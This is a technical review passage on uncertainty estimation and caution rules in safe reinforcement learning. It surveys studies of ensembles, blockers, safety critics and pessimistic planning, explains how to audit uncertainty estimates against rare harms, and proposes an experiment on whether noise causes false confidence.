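Some safeguards don't use an uncertainty estimate. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested two of them on small grids, each with one goal and one square of lava. Agents trained on a limited number of grids and then had one attempt at each unseen grid. Entering the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. An ordinary agent still entered the lava on some unseen grids after training on 1,000 others.

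One safeguard averaged the values predicted by nine separately trained networks. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained on the agent's record of which actions had led straight into lava. If the blocker rejected the agent's preferred action, the agent tried its next choice, and if the blocker rejected every action, the run ended. Both safeguards significantly reduced catastrophes. But with more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocker solved fewer unseen grids than ordinary agents, possibly because the blocker rejected safe actions.

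Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. In one example, a network acting alone would have stepped into the lava, but the average of all nine networks avoided it. The blocker instead needs a record of past catastrophes. These agents had one because they could fall into simulated lava as often as necessary.

Neither voting nor averaging across five agents significantly reduced catastrophes in CoinRun, a video game where the player jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the player dies a few steps after the bad jump and can't change course in mid-air.

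Disagreement was still useful as a warning in CoinRun. The researchers combined the average and the standard deviation of the five agents' value predictions into a score for deciding when to call a human. On 1,000 unseen levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead for agents trained on only 10 levels. It helped less with predictions 10 steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels. A warning one step ahead may come after the agent has jumped and can no longer save itself. The experiment did not measure how many catastrophes a human could have prevented.

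### A threshold with a fallback

A threshold is more useful when the agent has a safe alternative and enough time to take it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained a simulated car with ten value networks, each paired with a fixed random network of the kind described earlier. The uncertainty score for an action was the standard deviation of the ten predicted values divided by their average. In test drives similar to the training drives, the score averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 on 99% of steps, so they set the threshold at 0.2. If every action scored above the threshold, the car gave way, braking harder than it normally could.

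In these test drives, the trained car occasionally collided with others when it drove without the threshold, but never when it used it. The researchers then raised the other cars' speed to as much as 20 metres per second, well above the training speeds. The fallback triggered more often as the speed rose, and the car avoided most of the collisions.

Hoel and colleagues explain that rare situations have little influence on training, so the networks continue to disagree there because each includes a different random network. This is encouraging for a robot that has rarely tried an action, although the experiment tested rare traffic situations rather than rare actions in familiar ones. The input also included the other cars' speeds, so faster cars made the input unfamiliar, which a patch of invisible ice would not do.

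A threshold provides no caution when the score is wrongly low, since it treats a score of 0.19 exactly like zero. Dividing by the average adds another weakness, because a mistake shared by all the networks can make an action look both better and more certain. Suppose the ten predictions for an action have a standard deviation of 0.15 and an average of 0.5. The score is 0.3, and the threshold rejects the action. If all ten networks overrate the action by 0.4, the average rises to 0.9 and the score falls to 0.17, so the action passes. Anyone using the formula also has to allow for negative averages, because a negative score would pass any positive threshold.

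The same researchers say that guaranteeing safety with a learned method is difficult, and that engineers often put a separate safety layer underneath it.

### Planning for the worst few models

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst of its most probable models. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, used a version that samples the models instead. In each round of planning, the agent draws N reward models from a large ensemble, finds the k models under which its current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. The agent plans for the average model when k and N are both 10, and is very cautious when k is 1 and N is 20.

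The agents trained on pictures of handwritten digits. They earned 1 point for a right label, nothing for a wrong one, and 0.25 points for asking for help with any picture. The researchers then showed them pictures of clothing and letters. The rewards had no randomness, so a rule that penalizes only noise would have given the agents no reason to ask for help.

An agent that trusted a single network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters when it planned for each picture separately, but with 29% and 6% when it made one plan for all the pictures of a kind.

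For example, suppose one ledge is worth −4 under model A and 5 under model B, another is worth 5 under A and −4 under B, and a detour is worth 0. A robot that plans for each ledge separately finds a worst case of −4 both times and takes the detour. A robot that plans for both together finds that walking them averages 0.5 under either model, which is better than the detour, so it walks both. The same averaging can hide a rare danger among many safe situations, even when the agent plans for the worst model.

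In another test, more closely related to noise, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards and trained the models on 1%, 10% or 100% of the digits. With 1% of the digits, planning for the worst models didn't make the agent ask for help with unfamiliar pictures more often. With 10% it did, and the effect was stronger than with the full dataset.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute the result at 1% to the networks' failure to learn that asking for help always gives about the same reward. A cautious agent needs to know which option is safe, and the noise made that harder to learn. The table shows how caution affected results on new pictures of digits when the agent planned for each picture separately.

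| Digits used in training | Correct, planning for the average | Correct, planning for the worst 1 of 20 | Asked for help, worst 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 2.5% |

With the smallest dataset, the cautious agent mislabeled about 7.2% of the digits, twice the 3.6% for the agent that planned for the average. It made more mistakes because it was pessimistic about every option, including the safe one.

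The agent was less cautious about clothing and letters when trained on all the data than on 10% of it, even though all the added data were digits. This resembles the chain in which familiar data weaken caution about something unfamiliar. But the extra data may not be the cause, because the listed settings imply about 47,000 training updates with 10% of the data and only about 12,000 with all of it. The researchers also didn't train on 1% or 10% of the data without noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

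In a driving experiment, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but later appeared on the road too. Agents that planned for the average model almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some models had learned from the ditches that hitting an obstacle is bad anywhere.

This rule fails if too few models predict the harm. If 5% of the models in the ensemble predict it, a draw of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% predict it, the chance is 18%. If none do, the agent isn't cautious about that harm, however many models it draws. The method also assumes the agent knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that can't predict where the wind will push it.

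### When the agent can't see the damage

An agent may visit a place thousands of times without receiving any information about the harm it does there. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) studies a robot that waters plants but sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a cactus.

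When all the cacti were in the right half, the robot never saw the penalty and watered them about as often as the other plants. If it had entered that half more often, it would have improved its state coverage but still learned nothing about cacti.

The researchers then put some cacti in the left half and added several new kinds of plant to the right half. They trained 500 reward models and had the robot plan for the worst 5 or the worst 1 of 10. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind about four times per run, nearly as often as the ordinary plants around it. Both cautious versions watered that kind about a fifth as often and watered the ordinary plants more than before.

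But these robots had already seen that watering some things is penalized. Mohammedalamen and Bowling didn't test cautious planning in the room where the robot never saw a cactus penalty. Cautious planning might still have helped there, because the robot also lost points for overwatering and for spilling water on the floor, and some models might have predicted a penalty for cacti too. If none had, planning for the worst model would have made no difference.

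### Caution that fades as the models agree

A smoother alternative to planning for the worst few models is to give more weight to all the models that predict low returns. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, value a policy as

(1/β) log E[exp(β × average return under the model)]

where E averages over the models in the posterior. A negative β makes the agent cautious, and a β close to zero makes it almost neutral. For small β, the formula is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the epistemic variance. Noise within a model has no effect, because the formula uses only each model's average return.

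For the five models at the start of this section, the robot values the ledge at 0.98 when β = −10. Making β more negative moves the value towards the lowest prediction, 0.9, but never below it. The detour is worth only 0.8, so no setting of β can make the robot decline the ledge. The engineer can't make up for a wrongly small ensemble spread by making β more negative. With a rule that deducts λ standard deviations, the robot does decline the ledge when λ is above 3.2, but no λ would be large enough if the models agreed exactly.

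As the posterior concentrates on one model, the formula approaches that model's average return, whatever β is. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis point out that the cautious and neutral policies then become the same. This is appropriate if the remaining model is right about the dangerous action, but any data that narrow the posterior can reduce caution, including data that don't involve that action.

Suppose a robot has two models of the ground. On firm ground, the ledge is worth 1.2. On loose ground, the robot slips on 5% of all steps, and the ledge is worth −3. The robot initially gives the two models equal weight and uses β = −1, so it values the ledge at −2.3 and takes the detour, which is worth 0.8. It then takes 100 steps along the detour without slipping. The weight of the loose-ground model falls to 0.6% and the value of the ledge rises to 0.87, so the robot now chooses the ledge, even though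 it has never stepped on it.

This confidence is justified if the path and the ledge are the same kind of rock. Otherwise, the robot is wrong to assume that steps on the path tell it about the ledge, and the formula makes it act on that assumption. A robot that treated the two surfaces as separate would learn nothing about the ledge from those 100 steps and would still value it at −2.3. Irrelevant data therefore reduce an agent's caution only when the agent treats them as relevant.

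The experiments don't show clearly how well the rule works. In a grid where agents could fall, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, with a minor difference in falls. In an option-pricing experiment, the agent with β = −0.001 was "overly cautious", while those with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. The formula predicts the opposite order, so an engineer can't assume that a more negative β will make an agent more cautious in practice.

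### Adjusting caution to the size of past errors

Ensemble disagreement has no natural scale, so it is hard to choose a penalty or a threshold. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) tries to solve this for agents that learn from a fixed log by dividing disagreement by q, the 90th percentile of the prediction errors on held-out data. A prediction error is the gap between the value predicted for a state and the reward received plus the discounted value predicted for the next state.

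This ratio sets how optimistically the agent values a state. In the usual setup, optimism runs from 0.5, where the value is an average over the logged actions, to 0.9, where it is weighted towards the best of them. A ratio of 2 gives an optimism of 0.50, a ratio of 1 gives 0.70, and a ratio of 0.5 gives 0.87.

Under this formula, environmental noise can directly weaken caution. Wind makes the next reward and state harder to predict, which increases the prediction errors and therefore q. If q doubles and disagreement stays the same, a ratio of 1 becomes 0.5 and optimism rises from 0.70 to 0.87. Because the whole dataset shares one q, wind in a fifth of the log can determine q and make the agent more optimistic about a calm ledge it has little data on. This follows from the formula, but Upadhyay didn't vary the noise, and noise might also increase disagreement enough to cancel the effect.

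The method that produces q is called *conformal prediction*. If new data come from the same source as the held-out data, at least 90% of new prediction errors should be no larger than q. This guarantee holds on average over the data, not for any particular state, and it doesn't cover disagreement. The disagreement is also about the state's value rather than each action's, so it has the same flaw as counting by state.

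The agent learns its policy by imitating logged actions, giving more weight to those that seem better. This offers some protection, because an action missing from the log gets no direct support, however low its uncertainty. But the weight rises steeply with how much better an action seems. With the listed settings, if the robot took an action on 2.5% of its visits and that action seems 1 point better than the others, the robot should end up choosing it on about a third of visits.

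Upadhyay reports that UNIQ beat the method it builds on in all nine simulated walking and running tasks, with an average score of 85.2 against 81.6. But a smaller test shows that an agent can score well without a working uncertainty estimate. It used an ensemble of one network, so disagreement was always zero, which the paper calls "maximum optimism everywhere". This version averaged 59.1 on four tasks, against 59.4 for the full method. Upadhyay attributes the near tie to the particular settings and tasks, and each figure comes from a single training run.

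Too much caution was easier to see. UNIQ can also penalize disagreement by subtracting a multiple of it from the value of the next state. On one hopping task, a multiple of 1 lowered the score to 13.7, from 58.1 without the penalty. The best multiple differed between tasks, so the penalty still needed tuning even with the division by q.

### Extra caution only where the critic is uncertain

A *safety critic* is a network that predicts how much future harm an action will lead to. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains one to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its mistakes tend to be on the safe side. The drawback is that the agent may also avoid safe actions.

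*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) applies extra caution selectively. It multiplies the critic's conservative training term by log(1 + u), where u is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for a state and action, and doubles the result if the predicted harm is above average. Before any doubling, an uncertainty of 9 gives a weight of 2.3, 1 gives 0.7, and zero gives zero. If the estimate is wrongly zero, the method adds no extra caution for that action, even when the predicted harm is above average.

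After each update, the method also refines the critic. It finds the most uncertain state-action pairs in the agent's memory and trains the critic towards harm values interpolated from nearby pairs with low uncertainty. The paper describes this as reducing epistemic uncertainty, but the step collects no new data. On the robot's ledge, the nearest low-uncertainty examples might be thousands of safe steps at the edge, which would give the shortcut a low predicted harm. The refinement works well only if danger changes gradually between neighbouring states and actions.

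The refinement step did help in the tests, lowering average harm in all six environments. The comparison with other critics was more mixed. The table shows average reward and harm in two tasks where a simulated car had to press buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Method | First task, reward | First task, harm | Second task, reward | Second task, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
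| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Selective method | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, compares the selective method with the agent that had no safety critic. The ordinary critic led to less harm than the selective method on both tasks, though it lost most of the reward on the second. Bethell and colleagues therefore show a better balance between reward and harm, as they intended. For a robot whose worst outcome is a fall it can't recover from, the ordinary critic might still be the better choice, despite the lower reward.

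### Limits that hold whatever the estimate is

All the rules in this section that use an uncertainty estimate become less cautious when that estimate is too low. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends that AI systems prefer solutions they are highly confident are permissible, "provided its confidence levels are sufficiently well calibrated". When a system is uncertain, the paper recommends a safe default or a request for human help, but a falsely confident system would not detect the need for either.

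One remedy is to set a minimum penalty based on the log. The engineer can replace the ensemble's standard deviation with the larger of that figure and the noise standard deviation divided by √n, where n is how often the robot has tried that action in similar states. For the ledge at the start of this section, four walks give a minimum of 1, so the epistemic rule values the ledge at −1 and the robot takes the detour. After 1,000 walks the minimum is 0.063, and the robot can use the ledge. This protects the robot when the ensemble's members agree despite having little data. It still depends on a correct noise estimate and an unchanged environment, and it needs a separate allowance for rare disasters that haven't yet appeared in the log.

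A limit on exposure needs fewer assumptions. The earlier shortcut causes a fall once in 500 trips, for an average net loss of about 1 point per trip. Suppose a robot wrongly considers the shortcut safe but must stop for a human review after 50 trips. Its expected loss before the review is about 50 points, whatever its estimator outputs. The robot still has about a 10% chance of falling during those trips, so this limit is too weak if a single fall would destroy it.

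The theory of irreversible mistakes also relies on limits from outside the estimate. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent without a mentor that repeatedly chooses between doing nothing, which always earns zero, and attempting a task that could cause unlimited losses. Their algorithm acts only inside a trusted region, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. They prove that its average shortfall compared with the best policy approaches zero over time. The proof assumes that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that similar situations have similar rewards. The second assumption fits poorly near a drop, where a few centimetres can separate a safe step from a fall.

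The simplest limit is a fixed barrier that keeps the robot a metre from the drop. It doesn't depend on an ensemble, a count or a noise estimate, and it still works when the ledge freezes overnight, as long as the robot can locate the barrier and stop before it. But the robot can never use the ledge, even after 1,000 good walks have shown that the ledge route is worth 0.2 points more than the detour. That loss is small if a fall would destroy the robot, but unnecessary if the robot would only lose a few points.

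## Testing the estimate at the decisions where it matters

A fixed barrier protects a robot whatever its estimator outputs, but a caution rule that uses the estimate can fail when the estimate is wrong. An estimator can be accurate on thousands of safe steps and wrong about the one action that ends in a fall, so engineers have to test it on that action.

### An audit in five steps

An engineer who has a simulator can test the estimate in this order:

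1. List the dangerous actions. The list should come from knowledge of the task, because a falsely confident agent gives no warning about the actions it is wrong about. It should include actions that the agent now avoids, since a small change in the caution rule could lead the agent to take them.
2. Count the data behind each action, meaning how often the agent tried it in similar states and how many of those tries ended in harm.
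3. Record the agent's prediction and its estimated uncertainty for each state and action, before running any trials.
4. Put the simulated agent in that state, force the action, and let the agent follow its usual policy from there. Repeat this many times with fresh random events.
5. Compare the predicted harm with the harm that occurred.

Suppose the robot has logged 250 trips on the shortcut beside the drop without a fall, and it predicts an average loss of zero from falls, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.5 points. The engineer tests this by forcing the robot to take the shortcut 2,000 times. If one trip in 500 really ends in a fall that loses 1,000 points, the robot will fall about four times, for an average loss of 2 points per trip, and the prediction will be off by four of its standard deviations. However, the measured loss has a standard error of about 1 point, and reducing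 that to 0.25 would take about 32,000 trips.

One large error doesn't prove that an estimator is faulty, because unlucky data can mislead even a good one. The engineer can repeat the test on many dangerous actions, or retrain the agent on fresh logs, much as Jiménez and colleagues did to build their reference distribution. The audit also can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as ice that forms after training.

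### Auditing 33 game-playing agents

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) reports a large audit of this kind, covering 33 agents that played simplified versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. The agents used three algorithms that predict the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of just the average.

The audit looked for *risk trade-offs*. Suppose a network predicts that one action returns 4 points for certain and another returns 0 or 8 with equal probability. The averages are the same, so the choice depends on how much the agent dislikes risk. If the second action returned 1 or 3 instead, the first would always be better, and there would be no trade-off. To measure the size of a trade-off, Prasad sorted each action's returns, paired them in order, averaged the distances between the pairs and subtracted the difference between the two actions' average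 returns. This gives 4 in the first example and 0 in the second.

For each agent, Prasad ranked 2,000 states by the size of the predicted trade-off and audited 49 of them from all parts of the ranking. At each audited state, Prasad restarted the simulator 2,000 times for each of the two actions with the highest predicted averages.

These runs refuted 40% to 95% of the top 2% of predictions, depending on the game and the algorithm. A prediction was refuted if its trade-off was larger than the real outcomes could plausibly support. After a correction for the number of tests, the runs did not confirm a trade-off at any of the 1,617 audited states. For the main algorithm, 79% of the top predictions were refuted, compared with 81% when Prasad randomly shuffled the predictions between states, so the agents were no better than chance at locating risk.

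An audit that confirms nothing might be faulty, so Prasad built a control environment with known risks. At each of ten steps, the agent could take a safe half point or gamble on a coin toss with the same average payoff. The audit confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs there. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every gamble size. The agents' predictions were also accurate in the control environment, where the size of each gamble was visible and the result came immediately.

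Prasad also tested whether the predictions led to safer choices. The table covers the main algorithm at highly ranked states where one action actually had better results in its worst 10% of outcomes.

| Game | States | Chose the safer action, using predicted risk | Chose the safer action, using the predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

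The predictions helped in Breakout, did worse than chance in Seaquest and made little difference in Asterix. The samples are small, but the Seaquest result was clearer when Prasad compared the worst 25% of outcomes, where the action predicted to be less risky was the safer one only 24% of the time. An engineer observing only the agent could not have told which games had useful predictions.

In most of the refuted predictions, the agents predicted risks that didn't exist, which is the reverse of false confidence. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 runs ended with the same return, yet the network predicted a trade-off. The games also contained no confirmed trade-offs for the agents to overlook. Seaquest is more worrying because an agent that followed its predictions there would usually have picked the riskier action as the safer one.

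The predicted distributions are meant to describe randomness in the game, so this does not directly test an epistemic estimate. But the same method works for epistemic estimates if the engineer picks the states differently. Prasad concentrated on states where the agent predicted the most risk, while an audit for false confidence must also include dangerous actions for which the agent predicts little risk.

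Averaging five networks reduced the share of refuted predictions in all three games, but in Seaquest 98% of the top predictions still failed. Rescaling the predictions to match real outcomes worked in the control environment. In the games, it reduced failures only by shrinking the predictions until they no longer indicated any real trade-off.

### Two traps

Prasad's first two audits gave convincing but wrong results. The first went wrong because of how the program saved each state. A simulator draws its random events from a generator whose internal state determines every later draw. The program copied the whole simulator, including the generator, so every restarted run replayed the same events.

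On the ledge, 2,000 such trips would give no more information than one. With a fall rate of one in 500, there is a 99.8% chance that all 2,000 would be safe. Prasad noticed the fault only because a game with random events kept unfolding in the same way. The fix is to give each copy a new random seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

The second audit counted sampling noise as an effect. Two sets of runs of the same action differ by chance, and because the measure of trade-offs can't be negative, these differences don't cancel out. When an action was compared with itself in one high-variance Breakout state, with 200 runs per set, the measured trade-off averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in one comparison out of twenty. A fixed threshold of 0.05 confirmed two-thirds of the predictions, and all of those confirmations were wrong.

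To avoid this, Prasad split the runs of a single action into two halves and measured the apparent trade-off between them. A real trade-off has to be larger than the ones such splits produce by chance in the same state with a similar number of runs.

### How many trials rare harm requires

If an action causes harm with probability p, then n independent trials all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p after n harmless trials:

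p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, applies the bound to robots and gets 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. The table extends the calculation to the shortcut, where the agent loses 1,000 points if it falls.

| Trials without a fall | 95% upper bound on the fall rate | Average loss at that rate |
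|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 points |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 points |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 points |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2 points |

The robot's 250 safe tries are therefore consistent with a fall rate six times the true one. Showing that the rate is below one in 500 takes about 1,500 trials without a fall, and the shortcut will probably fail that test unless its true fall rate is much lower. If the true rate were one in 5,000, it would pass about 74% of the time. If the robot falls once, the test takes about 2,400 trials instead.

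Less demanding standards need far fewer trials. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying trained agents, about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. With one failure, the same standard requires 77 runs.

Comparing two rare risks is even harder. An engineer needs roughly 23,500 trials of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a fall rate of one in 500 and one in 1,000.

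These figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Using fresh random seeds in a simulator avoids much of this problem, but applying the formula to the 2,000 trips from the copied generator would give a misleading bound of 0.15%.

The bound also assumes that the tester would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a study before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The plant-watering robot that couldn't see its penalties would have recorded zero harm to cacti no matter how many trials it ran.

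### Errors that an average hides

A common calibration test checks whether about 68% of prediction errors are smaller than one predicted standard deviation, as expected for a bell curve. Suppose a dangerous action makes up 2.5% of the test data and all its errors exceed one predicted standard deviation, while the estimator is perfectly calibrated on everything else. The overall share is still 66.6%, so the estimator looks almost perfectly calibrated. If the test data contain no falls, the score can't reflect the danger.

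An uncertainty estimate can also rank errors well but understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the published code and trained model for the real-robot method mentioned earlier, which penalizes uncertain transitions. After 100 simulated steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the errors, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation.

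One reason was that the program gave every network the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so differences between their predictions couldn't build up from step to step. When each network continued from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. A larger penalty can correct a constant error in scale, but here the shortfall grew with the number of steps. Singh didn't train any agents with the penalty, so the harm it might cause is unknown.

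A well-calibrated uncertainty estimate can still be a poor measure of danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an arena with fixed and moving obstacles. The robot's prediction models passed a standard calibration test, but ensemble disagreement identified collisions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60. Penalizing disagreement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, while penalizing closeness to obstacles reduced it to 1%.

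Wang explains that the models agreed about moving obstacles once the robot had detected them, so disagreement was often low where a collision was likely. Their agreement may have been justified, since a robot can still hit an obstacle whose movement is predictable. The rise to 34% is less certain than the disagreement penalty's failure to make the robot safer. With 200 runs per setting, the rise is under two standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent, and the reported significance test compares the penalty with a learned collision predictor rather than with no penalty.

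Wang recommends comparing the proposed warning signal with real outcomes before deployment and rejecting it if its AUROC is below 0.65 or its correlation with harm is below 0.3. The engineer should calculate these figures separately for a rare action, because otherwise the thousands of ordinary steps will determine the result.

### A plain count as the baseline

An uncertainty estimate may measure little more than the amount of data. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that follow spoken-style instructions using camera images. They ranked ten household tasks by several uncertainty scores and compared the rankings with how often the robots failed.

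For comparison, they added a score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of demonstrations of the task in the training data. Its rank correlation with failure was 0.82, against 0.77 for their best new score and 0.75 for the best ensemble score. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the count-based score matched the others but didn't clearly beat them.

At first, the training data included only three of the ten tasks, and the robots almost always failed the other seven, so any score that reflected whether a task had demonstrations would have done well on the test.

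Ranking different starting positions within a task was much harder. The count is the same for every starting position, so it can't rank them. The learned scores were only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.61 for the four main ones. The outcomes were also noisy, and after ten rounds of further training, 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated runs from the same start.

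When Keller and colleagues changed the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction, the main scores predicted failures within a task with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.79. But unfamiliar inputs weren't always harmful. Some changes that a score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the robot fail every time.

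Keller and colleagues recommend reporting a baseline such as the demonstration count, separating results between tasks from results within them, and repeating runs to measure the noise. For the robot on the ledge, the right baseline is the number of times it has tried each action in each state. An ensemble that ranks dangerous actions no better than this count adds nothing to the ranking. But the count doesn't apply to entirely new situations.

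### The nearest published experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows every step from noise to a reckless choice. The closest is a driving test in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated car can take a short road across three hazardous squares or a long detour. Each hazardous square causes a crash 10% of the time, so about 27% of drives on the short road end in a crash.

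The car plans from a fixed log that contains 1,000 safe visits to every ordinary square but only 1 to 50 visits to each hazardous one. Löhr and colleagues drew 150 logs for each setting and tested each resulting route on 1,000 drives.

One agent planned for the worst 10% of outcomes but treated the recorded crash rates as the true rates. If the log contained no crashes on the short road, the agent predicted no risk and drove into the hazards. Another agent planned for the same worst outcomes but considered every crash rate that was reasonably consistent with the log. After k visits without a crash, it considered rates up to 1 − 0.15^(1/k), which is the bound from above with 0.15 in place of 0.05. This limit is 85% after one visit, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. This agent never crashed, however small the log.

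The experiment shows how a lack of data about one place can lead to crashes when the planner doesn't account for it. It doesn't show that noise causes this mistake, because the researchers set the number of visits directly, the car always moved as intended, and there was no forced exploration. The estimates came from counts, so the test didn't involve an overconfident neural network.

The short road also had the higher average return, 20.4 points against 14 for the detour. Taking it was a mistake only for a risk-averse agent, so the choice wouldn't count as reckless in the sense used here.

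Other experiments each test only part of the path from noise to false confidence. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected a new log at each level of action noise and reports that mild noise occasionally improved performance, which it attributes to better coverage of states and actions. *MDP Playground* suggests that random transitions may have helped one algorithm that otherwise explored too little. Both papers measured performance, not uncertainty. The coverage test in *SEVI* measured uncertainty but varied only the amount of data.

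Image classification can be used to test how noise affects the estimate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and measured how much the epistemic estimate rose for each percentage increase in the aleatoric estimate. In a similar test, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the estimates depended much more on the estimator than on the dataset. An experiment with agents should therefore compare several estimators.

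### An experiment on the whole chain

A small grid would be enough for a first test, because the researchers could set every probability and calculate the true value of each action. If the shortcut saves 1 point but causes a fall 2% of the time, and each fall subtracts 100 points, the shortcut scores 1 point less than the detour on average.

While the agents collect data, the researchers would vary how often wind pushes the robot to a neighbouring square (0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of steps) and how often they force it to explore (0%, 1%, 10% or 30% of steps). The wind should blow only on the ground before the edge, so that it affects how the robot reaches the edge but not the value of either route. Separate runs could vary the scatter in the shortcut's reward while keeping its average the same.

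Each log would come in two versions. The first would be the log as the agent collected it, with however many tries of the shortcut the agent happened to make. For the second, the researchers would add or remove tries until the log contained exactly 25, all without a fall, and leave the rest of the data unchanged. Such a log wouldn't be unusual, since about 60% of random sets of 25 tries would contain no fall.

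With a uniform prior on the fall rate, the correct epistemic standard deviation for the expected loss is 3.6 points in every edited log, however windy the approach was. An agent that expects to gain 1 point from the shortcut and deducts one epistemic standard deviation should therefore take the detour. It takes the shortcut only if it estimates that standard deviation at less than 1 point.

For each condition, the researchers would record the estimated uncertainty for the shortcut, the error in its predicted value, and the share of trained agents that take it. Each agent counts as one independent result, because all its trips depend on the same log. About 60 agents per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share that take the shortcut.

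The experiment also needs controls with known answers, like Prasad's coin tosses. On the edited logs, an agent that counts only visits to the edge should become falsely confident as the visits increase, while one that counts tries of the shortcut should not. If this difference doesn't appear, something is wrong with the experiment.

To test whether low uncertainty causes the harmful choice, the researchers would replace the estimate for the shortcut with the correct 3.6 points and change nothing else.

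| Link | Outcome that supports it | Outcome that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise widens state coverage | The robot visits more states, or reaches the edge more often | Coverage stays the same or shrinks |
| Wider coverage adds evidence about the shortcut | Tries of the shortcut increase in the original logs | Visits to the edge increase but tries don't |
| Noise lowers the estimate without adding evidence | The estimate falls in the edited logs | The estimate stays the same or rises |
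| The lower estimate is false confidence | It falls well below 3.6 points while the prediction error remains | It stays close to 3.6 points |
| False confidence causes recklessness | More agents take the shortcut, and the corrected estimate stops them | The agents take the detour anyway, or the correction makes no difference |

If the estimate falls only in the original logs, and the agent tries the shortcut increasingly often in those logs, its confidence is probably justified. If the estimate also falls in the edited logs, the agent is treating familiarity with its surroundings as evidence about the action.

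Some estimators may fail under every condition. If a bootstrap ensemble's agents take the shortcut in every edited log, with or without wind, they are falsely confident, but the experiment provides no evidence that noise is the cause.
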